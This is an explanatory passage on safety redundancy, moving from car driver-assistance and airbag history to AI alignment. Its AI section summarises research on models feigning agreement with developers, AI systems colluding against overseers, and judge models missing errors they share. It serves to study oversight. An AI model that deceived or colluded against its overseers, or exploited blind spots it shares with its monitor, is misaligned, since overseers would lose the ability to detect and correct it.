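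But both stacks get their data from the same car, so glare that hides the lorry from the cameras hides it from both. RoboHorizon reports that both run on a single Orin chip, so a failure of the chip or its power supply could stop them together. It also reports that the car uses no lidar or detailed maps. A shared map would add another common weakness, because an outdated one could mislead both planners. If the engineers who specified the system overlooked a situation, the rules and the tests may both omit it. If they developed both stacks from the same recorded drives, both will have had little exposure to situations that are rare in those recordings.

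This description includes no duplicate of the component that chooses between the paths. With only two paths, that component can't take a majority vote, so it has to assess which path is safer, and it can get this wrong. BMW's voter has an easier task because it only checks whether two of three channels have signalled for braking. The CLA's driver still has to supervise, which provides a third channel that doesn't depend on the car's sensors or chip. A robotaxi with the same two stacks wouldn't have that third channel.

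Some designs merge the channels much earlier. In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) propose separate encoders for camera and lidar data that feed one shared neural network. If one sensor fails, the other keeps supplying information, but a fault in the shared network affects everything after it. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying that the encoders' outputs are independent to future work.

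### Layers of AI safety

AI developers increasingly describe their safety work as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that are unlikely to all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic that brake engineers use. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10 percent of cases if they always failed together.

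To find out which is closer to the truth, they compare seven techniques. Three rely on feedback: RLHF; RLAIF, in which an AI gives the feedback; and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. "Scientist AI" would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger one on the results.

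Dung and Mai then ask which of seven conditions could make each technique fail:

- **Cost:** the technique costs so much performance or money that developers won't use it.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump.
- **Deception:** models learn early in training to feign agreement with their developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
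- **Spillover:** further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- **Judging:** checking an answer is no easier than producing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spillover | Judging | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
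| RLHF | | × | × | | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | | | × | | | | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | | ? | | | |
| Iterated amplification | × | | | | | | × |

The three feedback techniques need few resources and fit current training methods, but they share five weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering share only one, so they would make a better pair if debate works in practice. Nobody has yet established that it does for the most capable models.

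These entries are judgements that Dung and Mai reached by argument, and they call the analysis exploratory. Some are doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. A cross means only that a technique might fail in that condition. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that models become deceptive early, and that each of three techniques then fails half the time, independently of the others. Each technique has a 5 percent chance of failing, and there is a 1.25 percent chance that all three fail. The extra layers help, but multiplying the three 5 percent chances together would give 0.0125 percent, a hundredth of the actual chance. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards around the model, which may fail for different reasons.

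### Do different models make different mistakes?

Having one company's model check another's may add less diversity than a developer hopes, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

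Models would be expected to share more mistakes than random picking would produce, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Shared mistakes still matter when one model checks another, because the checker will approve the mistakes it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that continues, adding a second checker will help less as models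 improve, even though each checker will be better on its own.

Correlation also limits what a crowd of models can add. If the errors of any two estimates correlate at $\rho$, the average of $N$ estimates is only as good as the average of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating quantities. Thirty such estimates are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of them could be worth more than 1.7.

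Voting has a similar problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority didn't always choose it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems could have faulty answer keys, but the gap suggests that checking models in pairs can miss causes of failure that affect all of them.

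*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlate at 0.74 to 0.82. This figure deserves less weight because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens, so even excellent forecasters would have correlated errors.

These studies measure wrong answers to questions, and dangerous behaviour might be more or less correlated between models than wrong answers are. Even so, they show that a second model coming from a different company is poor evidence that the two will fail independently.

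Huang's principle of "redundancy and diversity" therefore carries over to AI, but his comparison with aircraft doesn't show that AI systems have the independence it requires. Developers would have to demonstrate that independence by measuring how often a model and its monitor fail on the same cases and by looking for what the two share. In cars, some of the most dependable independence comes from protections that work without interpreting the situation. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system whose steering could suddenly pull too hard for the driver to resist. Engineers can cap the steering force, and the cap works whether or not the software has detected the lane. The nearest equivalent for AI is to restrict what a system has permission to do, as Huang recommends. A model without access to a bank account can't empty it, even if the model and its monitor make the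 same mistake. But developers will be under pressure to grant access, because the model would need it for useful tasks such as paying bills.

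## Why did airbags take decades to arrive, and whom did they harm?

A cap on steering force works without having to detect a crash, but an airbag has to inflate in a serious crash and stay folded when the car hits a kerb. Its sensors have about a hundredth of a second to tell the two apart. Inventors patented the idea in the early 1950s, but American law didn't require airbags in all new cars until the 1998 model year. By 2009, airbags had saved about 28,000 people in the United States and killed nearly 300, most of them children.

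### From impact to inflation

Suppose a car hits a wall at 48 km/h (30 mph) and stops in a tenth of a second. The car slows at about 133 metres per second squared, while an unbelted driver carries on at the old speed. Relative to the car, the driver moves forward by

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2$$

Designers have traditionally wanted the bag full before the driver has moved 5 inches (12.7 centimetres), and have allowed 30 milliseconds to fill it. The driver covers that distance in 44 milliseconds, so the bag must fire within about 14 milliseconds, by which time the driver has moved little more than a centimetre.

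The sensors measure the car's deceleration, and if it passes a set level, an electric current ignites a solid propellant. In the early designs this was sodium azide, which gives off nitrogen as it burns. The gas swells the folded bag until the pressure splits the cover in the steering wheel. In cars from 1993, the front of the bag came out at up to 245 km/h on average. Once the bag has room to expand, its pressure drops to less than half the pressure that split the cover. The driver sinks into the bag and pushes gas out through vents at the back, so it gives way instead of throwing the driver back.

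All this depends on a gap between the driver and the wheel. In the late 1970s, General Motors researchers ran a dummy into a steering wheel on a test sled at 37 km/h and fired the airbag at different moments.

| Airbag | Gap when it fired | Compression of the dummy's chest |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46 mm |
| Fired after 9 milliseconds | Normal | 18 mm |
| Fired after 55 milliseconds | 4 cm | 58 mm |
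| Fired after 65 milliseconds | None | More than 84 mm, the most the dummy allowed |

The usual limit for avoiding serious injury is about 50 millimetres of chest compression. The bag more than halved the compression when there was a normal gap between the chest and the airbag cover, but with no gap the compression was far worse than with no airbag. A chest pressed against the cover keeps the bag from opening, so the gas behind it reaches more than three times the normal pressure. In a separate test without a crash, the bag pushed on a body-shaped block with about 20 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of two tonnes. A partly opened bag can also wrap under the chin and wrench the head backwards.

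A short driver has to sit near the wheel to reach the pedals, and may be inside the space the bag needs to inflate. On the passenger side, hard braking before a crash can slide an unbelted child off the seat and against the dashboard. A rear-facing infant seat puts the baby's head next to the airbag cover even without braking. Children are also lighter, so a force that slows a 78-kilogram man at 30 g (thirty times the acceleration of gravity) would slow a 20-kilogram child at 117 g.

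Airbags could be gentler if everyone wore a seat belt, because the belt would provide most of the restraint. American regulators wanted the bag to protect people who didn't wear one, so it had to stop an unbelted man in a 30 mph crash. Among frontal crashes bad enough for the car to need towing, only about 3 percent involve a change of speed above 30 mph, while 72 percent involve one below 15 mph. The bag fired in about half of those milder crashes, often with more force than the occupants needed.

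### The fight over Standard 208

John Hetrick applied for an American patent in August 1952 for a cushion that would inflate when a car slowed suddenly, according to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history that IIHS supported. The German inventor Walter Linderer had applied ten months earlier. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader said that Ford and General Motors looked into the idea around 1958 and dropped it. In 1966 Carl Clark, who had worked on airbags for spacecraft, told Congress that engineers still had to develop ways to inflate and deflate the bag quickly enough. So the early delay was at least partly technical.

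General Motors had a working airbag system by 1973. It sold 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags to the government that year, then 10,321 Buicks, Oldsmobiles and Cadillacs with them from 1974 to 1976. Two more decades passed before every new car had airbags, and most of that time was spent arguing about Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208. The standard began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts. Too few people wore them, so the government turned to "passive restraints", which protect people without their having to do anything. These were either airbags or automatic seat belts, which are attached to the door and wrap around the occupant when it closes.

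| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1970 | NHTSA adds passive protection to the standard |
| 1972 | It sets a deadline of August 1975 for all front seats, and lets carmakers fit belts with an ignition interlock in the meantime |
| 1974 | Congress bans the interlock requirement |
| 1976 | Transportation Secretary William Coleman suspends the passive requirement |
| 1977 | His successor, Brock Adams, restores it for model years 1982 to 1984 |
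| 1981 | NHTSA rescinds it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the rescission unlawful |
| 1984 | Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole restores it, with a phase-in from September 1986 |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in cars by model year 1998 and in light trucks by 1999 |

The interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, did more than anything else to frighten officials. Most carmakers chose it over airbags for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Congress forbade NHTSA to require interlocks or continuous warning buzzers, and gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than belts. Two years later Coleman found airbags technically and economically feasible, but he suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist again. He proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars to win people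 over. Adams thought the trial unnecessary and cancelled it within months.

Carmakers objected to the cost of airbags, the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and the likely public reaction. In 1972 a federal court also found that the government's test procedure was not objective, because the rules specified the crash dummy too loosely. Opponents of the mandate wanted laws that made people wear the belts they already had. Supporters answered that the mandate was meant to protect people who wouldn't buckle up. In 1977 NHTSA estimated that passive restraints could prevent 12,000 deaths a year, and in 1980 it still expected them to prevent 9,000.

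Both sides were partly right. The safety researcher Leonard Evans estimated in 1991 that an airbag alone cut the risk of death in a front seat by 17 percent, a lap-and-shoulder belt alone by 41 percent, and the two together by 46 percent. Of 100 people who would have died with neither, 59 would still die with belts alone and 54 with both. Belts alone thus prevented more than twice as many deaths as airbags alone, as the carmakers' side had implied, but adding airbags still prevented about one in twelve of the deaths among people wearing belts. NHTSA's forecasts were too high. Kahane's figures imply that frontal airbags saved about 3,000 lives in 2012, when nearly all cars had them, though by then far more people wore belts.

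### The Supreme Court's answer in 1983

NHTSA argued for rescinding the standard because it no longer worked. In 1977 the agency had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in 99 percent, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off for good. The agency did not think this justified spending about $1 billion. It also feared "poisoning" public opinion against better restraints later. The government had reopened the question because the car industry was in financial trouble. Insurers sued over the decision to rescind the standard.

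In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) wrote that an agency may change its mind but must explain how its evidence supports its decision. If detachable belts were useless, he wrote, the obvious response was to disallow them and require airbags, which NHTSA itself still considered effective. NHTSA's statement never discussed that option. All nine justices agreed on this point. The opinion also said that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and lost.

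The justices split five to four over the belts. The majority thought NHTSA had been too quick to dismiss even the detachable automatic belts. Many people don't wear a belt because they forget to fasten it, but an automatic belt works until somebody disconnects it, so forgetful people would still be protected. Belt use in Volkswagen Rabbits was 34 percent with manual belts and 84 percent with automatic ones. NHTSA replied that the Rabbits had an interlock and that their buyers were not typical. The 1980 Chevrolet Chevette had no interlock, however, and belt use in it still rose from 31 to 70 percent with automatic belts. The objection about buyers is harder to answer, and the four dissenting justices found it a reasonable ground for doubt.

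The ruling sent the matter back to NHTSA without requiring airbags, and Dole's 1984 rule still let carmakers choose whether to install them. According to the Justice Department, the rule covered all new cars after four years. It gave carmakers extra credit for driver airbags and would have lapsed if enough states had passed belt laws by April 1989. Most carmakers met the first deadlines with automatic belts. Albaum recounts that driver airbags helped sell cars in the early 1990s because buyers thought them safer, and by then the industry had largely stopped resisting.

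### Children and small adults

Airbags also caused their first deaths in those years. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) reports that airbags had killed 296 people by January 2009: 191 children, 92 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Annual deaths rose to 52 in 1997 and fell to one in 2008. Half of the drivers died in crashes with a speed change of about 13 mph or less, and about three-quarters of them were women. Passenger airbags killed 183 of the children. Of these, 138 were unbelted or wrongly belted, usually in a car that braked before the crash, and 29 were babies in rear-facing seats. Eight were wearing a lap-and-shoulder belt.

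The official count leaves out some deaths. Kindelberger explains that the investigations covered only crashes of minor and moderate severity, with a speed change of up to 24 mph. In worse crashes it is harder to tell whether the airbag or the collision killed someone.

NHTSA reported these deaths alongside an estimated 28,244 lives saved. The benefit was very uneven. The table divides the figures by the seat each airbag was in front of, so the first row includes the eight children killed by driver airbags.

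| | Lives saved (estimate) | Deaths caused (confirmed) | Saved for each death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver airbags | 23,127 | 100 | 231 |
| Passenger airbags | 5,117 | 196 | 26 |

About 40 percent of the people saved had been wearing belts. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost was much worse for passengers when the danger first became widely known. Late in 1996, NHTSA described a "serious dilemma" and estimated that airbags had saved 164 front passengers so far. According to its later counts, they had killed 39 children and 2 adult passengers by the end of that year. For children, passenger airbags did more harm than good. A 1997 analysis found that children under 10 in the front passenger seat were 34 percent more likely to die in a frontal crash if the car had a passenger airbag.

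### What engineers already knew

The industry and the agency had reason to expect this. In 1972 researchers reported tests of positions a child might take near a passenger airbag, such as standing at the dashboard or kneeling on the seat. They found brain injuries when the head was in the bag's path and fatal organ damage when the chest was. Swedish researchers reached a similar conclusion in 1974, and saw an airbag throw a rear-facing infant seat that was resting against the dashboard. Two real cases then occurred in the General Motors cars. A doctor who had apparently fallen asleep died slumped against the wheel, and a one-month-old baby lying on the front seat slid forward under braking and into the bag. By 1982 researchers had identified 13 positions an unbelted child could end up in when a car braked.

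Carmakers also warned NHTSA. *Senate Should Pass on Joan Claybrook's Advice and Pass AV START Act*, an essay from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, cites a 1979 news report in which Joan Claybrook, then head of the agency, mocked General Motors for delaying airbags over a "hurry up style" finding that they hurt small children. The essay attacks Claybrook to support a bill on self-driving cars that she opposed, but the finding was correct. It was easy to dismiss as another excuse because it came from a company that was fighting the mandate.

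The required tests did not measure the danger airbags posed to children and small adults. For many years a car passed the airbag part of Standard 208 if it protected dummies the size of an average man. Engineers had other suitable dummies, since General Motors had used ones the size of small adults and a three-year-old in its own crash tests. But a carmaker that made its airbag gentler for a child risked failing the test with the unbelted male dummy, and the change would not have helped it pass any other required test.

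### Weaker bags and seats that sense who is in them

In 1997 NHTSA let carmakers replace the 30 mph crash into a barrier with a sled test that slowed the unbelted dummy more gradually, so bags could take longer to fill. Carmakers cut the peak pressure of their inflators by about 16 percent and the rate at which it rose by about 30 percent. By 1998, 84 percent of new vehicles had the weaker bags. Many carmakers also folded the bag differently or used straps inside it to limit how far it came out. Children in the front seat were 45 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash with these bags than with the first generation. Researchers found no matching loss of protection among adults, which suggests the original bags had been stronger than necessary.

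The advanced-airbag rule, which carmakers had to start meeting in September 2003, added tests with dummies of a small woman and of children aged one, three and six, some of them placed right against the bag. To pass, carmakers fitted sensors that estimate the weight on the passenger seat and detect the position of the driver's seat and whether people are wearing belts. The system can switch the bag off for a child, or fire it in stages so that it inflates with less force in a mild crash.

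Deaths fell partly because people changed their behavior. From 1995 the government, carmakers and insurers told parents to put children in the back, and many did. More people were also wearing belts. Both changes helped in cars that still had the old bags, which the new rules didn't apply to.

### Takata

The advanced bags addressed the danger to people who sat too close. By the time they were common, another fault was developing in the metal canister that holds the propellant, and it could kill someone sitting normally. The Japanese supplier Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant, which, as *More Takata airbags are being recalled* reports, can degrade in high humidity and then burn too quickly. Repeated temperature swings make this worse (Carrier Management, 2024). Propellant burns at its surface, so when the pressed tablets crumble or become porous, more of it burns at once. The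 pressure bursts the canister and drives pieces of metal through the bag.

The fault takes years to develop, so a test of new inflators could easily miss it. In the deaths that NHTSA knew of by 2023, the cars were on average 11 years old. Takata did find failures in its own tests, but it gave carmakers false results, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in a US court.

Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) attributes at least 28 deaths and over 400 injuries in the United States since 2009 to ruptured Takata airbags. More than twenty carmakers have recalled over 100 million vehicles worldwide, about 67 million of them in the United States. All the American deaths involved inflators without a drying agent. The recall that Honda and Toyota announced in November 2026 covers inflators with one. None of these has ruptured,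 and the companies acted on tests and simulations of how the propellant ages. This is better than waiting for injuries, but the recall also means that the drying agent may only have postponed the problem.

Repairs have since introduced a separate hazard. NHTSA has confirmed twelve ruptures of a Chinese-made inflator that was probably imported illegally. In at least ten of them, the inflator was installed after the original airbag had deployed in an earlier crash. NHTSA's *What to Know* lists several deaths in 2025 and 2026, all in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas.

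### Did the delay allow a better design?

Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, cite the airbag as evidence that deferring to the industry's timetable "may well have cost lives". But if NHTSA had enforced its 1975 deadline and carmakers had met it with airbags, millions of cars would have had powerful passenger bags at a time when few children wore belts and the electronics for sensing who was in the seat were far less developed. Many more children would probably have died, and the public might have rejected airbags as it had rejected the interlock.

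The decades of delay did not produce the better design. Researchers understood the danger to children by 1982, yet the passenger bags of the early 1990s were still strong enough to kill them. Carmakers and regulators made the bags safer only after deaths in ordinary traffic forced them to, and then it took them a few years. The General Motors passenger bag of 1973 already fired in two stages, as the later advanced bags did.

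The delay probably led to many more deaths among adults than it prevented among children. If airbags save about 3,000 people a year once every car has them, having them ten years earlier would have saved roughly 30,000. Even ten times as many airbag deaths as NHTSA counted would come to about 3,000. This estimate is rough because belt use and traffic changed so much, and it doesn't make it acceptable to kill children to save adults. It also doesn't apply to the rule that NHTSA rescinded in 1981, which would have brought automatic belts and hardly any airbags.

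Regulators could have required driver airbags first and held back passenger airbags until they passed tests with child dummies. This would have avoided most of the harm. On NHTSA's figures, driver airbags accounted for 82 percent of the lives saved and 8 of the 191 child deaths. Coleman's trial of 500,000 cars might not have revealed the danger to children. At the worst rate that NHTSA later recorded for any model year, 0.54 child deaths per million vehicles a year, the trial would have produced about one death every four years. Laboratory tests were a much more sensitive way to find the danger, and researchers had already run them in 1972.

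## What happened when lane-keeping grew into partial automation?

Partial automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes, grew out of a device that beeped when a car drifted over a lane marking. Engineers extended that device until it could hold a lane for hours, but crash records don't show that each extension made driving safer. Unlike an airbag, which protects a driver who has stopped paying attention, partial automation needs the driver to keep paying attention while having little to do.

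### From a warning to hands-free driving

| Function | What the car does | SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-departure warning | Beeps or vibrates when the car drifts over a marking without its indicator on | 0 |
| Lane-keeping assistance | Steers briefly back towards the lane | 0 |
| Emergency lane-keeping | Steers more firmly when the car is about to leave the road or enter another vehicle's path | 0 |
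| Lane centring | Steers all the time | 1, or 2 with adaptive cruise control |
| Hands-free driving | Does the same on approved roads while the driver's hands are off the wheel | 2 |

The European Union has required emergency lane-keeping on all new cars since 2024. Buyers mostly choose lane centring and hands-free driving for comfort, but all five functions rely on much the same camera behind the windscreen, and the four that steer can all use the power-steering motor. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but can't order changes, describes one such car, Ford's Mustang Mach-E, in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). For hands-free driving, the Mach-E adds a camera that watches the driver's eyes, a detailed map and a subscription.

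### How a car finds and holds its lane

Early software searched the camera image for narrow bright stripes on a dark road. Newer systems use a neural network that labels the pixels belonging to lane markings. The software then works out where those pixels lie on the ground. On a flat road, a point at distance $d$ appears

$$p = \frac{f h}{d}$$

pixels below the horizon, where $h$ is the height of the camera and $f$ depends on its lens and resolution. For a camera 1.3 metres up that spreads 2,000 pixels over 50 degrees, $f$ is about 2,140. A marking 20 metres ahead is then about 140 pixels below the horizon, and one 60 metres ahead is about 46. A stripe 12 centimetres wide covers 13 pixels at the nearer distance but only 4 at the farther one, so worn paint or a little snow can easily hide it.

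The software fits a curve to the markings on both sides and takes the line midway between them as the centre of the lane. Measured from the car, that line lies

$$y(x) = e + \theta x + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa x^2$$

to the left at a distance $x$ ahead. Here $e$ is the offset (how far the car is to the right of centre), $\theta$ is the heading error (how far it points to the right of the lane's direction) and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the road. A simple controller turns the front wheels left by

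$$\delta = L\kappa + k_1 e + k_2\theta$$

where $L$ is the distance between the axles. The first term follows the bend and the other two correct mistakes.

Suppose a car on a straight road at 108 km/h is 30 centimetres right of centre and points half a degree to the right. With reasonable settings for that speed ($k_1 = 0.003$ radians per metre and $k_2 = 0.18$), the offset contributes 0.05 degrees of steering and the heading error 0.09, so the wheels turn 0.14 degrees to the left. By the time the car points half a degree to the left, the heading term has changed sign and outweighs the offset term, so the controller starts to straighten the car before it reaches the centre. If the controller used only the offset, the car would reach the centre still pointing across the lane, overshoot, and weave from side to side.

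A warning system can use the same measurements to estimate when the car will cross the line. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a 3.6-metre lane, has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. At 108 km/h, it reaches the line in 3.4 seconds if it drifts at half a degree, but in 0.9 seconds at two degrees. A driver who needs a second to react can't correct the sharper drift in time, which is the main argument for letting the car steer.

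### Run-off-road crashes

Cicchino's study of lane departure warning, described in IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* (2017), found that cars with the system had 11 percent fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, and 21 percent fewer such crashes with injuries. Earlier studies had found much larger reductions, of nearly half in American lorry fleets and 53 percent in injury crashes among Volvos in Sweden.

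Many American drivers had switched the warning off, which may explain much of the difference. If a system prevents a share $E$ of crashes when it is on, and a share $u$ of drivers leave it on, the measured reduction in crashes is only $uE$. When IIHS inspected cars at dealerships around 2016, 51 percent had their lane system on. At that rate, reductions of 11 and 21 percent would correspond to about 22 and 41 percent for drivers who left it on, provided they were otherwise like the drivers who didn't. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that the share had risen to 87 percent. By then, more carmakers used vibration instead of beeps, and more had moved the off switch from a button into a menu.

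PARTS found small benefits in newer cars, despite this reason to expect larger ones. It compared cars that had each set of equipment with cars that had none, and counted only crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Equipment | All road departures | With moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −2% (−4.7 to +0.5) | −5% (−9.4 to +0.7) | No significant effect |
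| Warning and lane-keeping | −5% (−7.4 to −3.1) | −9% (−13.2 to −5.1) | No significant effect |
| Warning, lane-keeping and lane centring | −4% (−7.4 to −1.3) | −11% (−15.9 to −4.9) | −12% (−21.2 to −0.9) |

Corrective steering seems to do a little better than a warning alone. Adding lane centring makes no clear difference, since the intervals in the last two rows overlap almost completely. These estimates are less reliable than the ones for automatic braking because PARTS again measured exposure using crashes in which a car was hit from behind, and those happen less often on the fast rural roads that cars tend to run off.

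Even a small percentage reduction could matter, because single vehicles leaving the road accounted for 40 percent of American fatal crashes in 2014. If the 12 percent reduction in the table held for deaths, it would prevent about 5 percent of all fatal crashes, though given the interval, the figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 8 percent.

One reason for the small effect is that many of these drivers can't respond. IIHS's *Drivers who drift from lane and crash often dozing or ill* (2016) describes a study of 631 serious lane-drift crashes in which 17 percent of drivers were asleep and another 17 percent had passed out or had a medical emergency such as a seizure or heart attack. A brief nudge returns the car to its lane, but with nobody in control it may drift out again. To save the driver, the car would have to detect that the driver isn't responding and then stop.

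### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

In theory, a car that always steers towards the centre of its lane should rarely reach the edge. An early bulletin from the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS that studies insurance claims, concluded that Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist, was preventing crashes. In HLDI's 2021 analysis, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8 percent fewer claims for damage to other people's property, but adaptive cruise control and ProPILOT Assist brought no further reduction. BMW's system added no significant benefit either, although adaptive cruise control alone did seem to help in BMWs.

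Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so thousands of claims for car-park dents could hide a benefit on motorways. Cicchino therefore went back to police reports from 17 states, as IIHS (2024) reports, and looked only at the kinds of crash that partial automation might prevent. This time the Nissan system appeared to help. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance equipment, rear-end crash rates were 49 percent lower with warning and automatic braking, 54 percent lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62 percent lower with ProPILOT Assist.

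Cicchino then checked where the extra reduction occurred. Drivers use partial automation mainly on motorways, and below 37 mph Nissan's lane centring works only when there is a car ahead to follow. If the automation were preventing the crashes, the benefit should have been smaller on slow roads, but it was just as large there. Something else about these cars or their owners was probably responsible. Better headlights are a good candidate, because Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. Among the BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane-departure crashes on any type of road.

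Neither organisation could tell whether the automation was on when a car crashed. Most owners use it only occasionally, so the studies could have missed a modest benefit or a modest harm. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may do better. But the studies provide no evidence that partial automation is safer because it does more than the devices it grew out of, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, put it in the same class as "power windows or heated seats".

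Tesla has long answered its critics with its own figures, which show far more miles between crashes with Autopilot on than for American cars in general. Differences in road type distort this comparison. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million on other roads, and that the automation has no effect. If 95 percent of automated miles are on motorways but only 30 percent of ordinary miles are, there will be 1.15 crashes per million automated miles and 3.1 per million ordinary miles. The automation would then appear to prevent 63 percent of crashes, even though the whole difference comes from where the cars were driven.

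### Tesla Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it had driven into emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the Tesla had hit something in front of it even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Thirteen of those crashes were fatal.

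Autopilot had monitored drivers' attention mainly by sensing whether their hands were turning the wheel slightly, which is weak evidence of where they were looking. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because these checks might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out new software with more prominent alerts and a lockout for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

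In 2025 a jury considered one of the earlier crashes. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator was overriding the cruise control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it wasn't designed for.

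The jurors blamed both the driver and Tesla. They found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation supports Tesla, and its *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't be punished for an accident that the jury attributed mainly to the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a July 2026 brief in which Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages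 to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

### Stationary vehicles ahead

Other makers' systems have failed in much the same way. In early 2024, two Ford Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, and killed three people. Neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered. Both times, the vehicle just ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the way moments earlier.

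Ford's adaptive cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph to avoid false activations. Emergency braking still operates at those speeds, but it needs strong agreement between radar and camera. Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to recognise a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. Setting the threshold there is defensible if the driver is watching the road. But the Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the San Antonio driver was apparently looking at the navigation screen.

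AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that Ford promised "serious consideration" of the NTSB's recommendations and that NHTSA is also investigating BlueCruise. In September 2026, NHTSA opened a case on comma.ai's openpilot, which adds automated driving features to existing cars. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes were into stopped vehicles.

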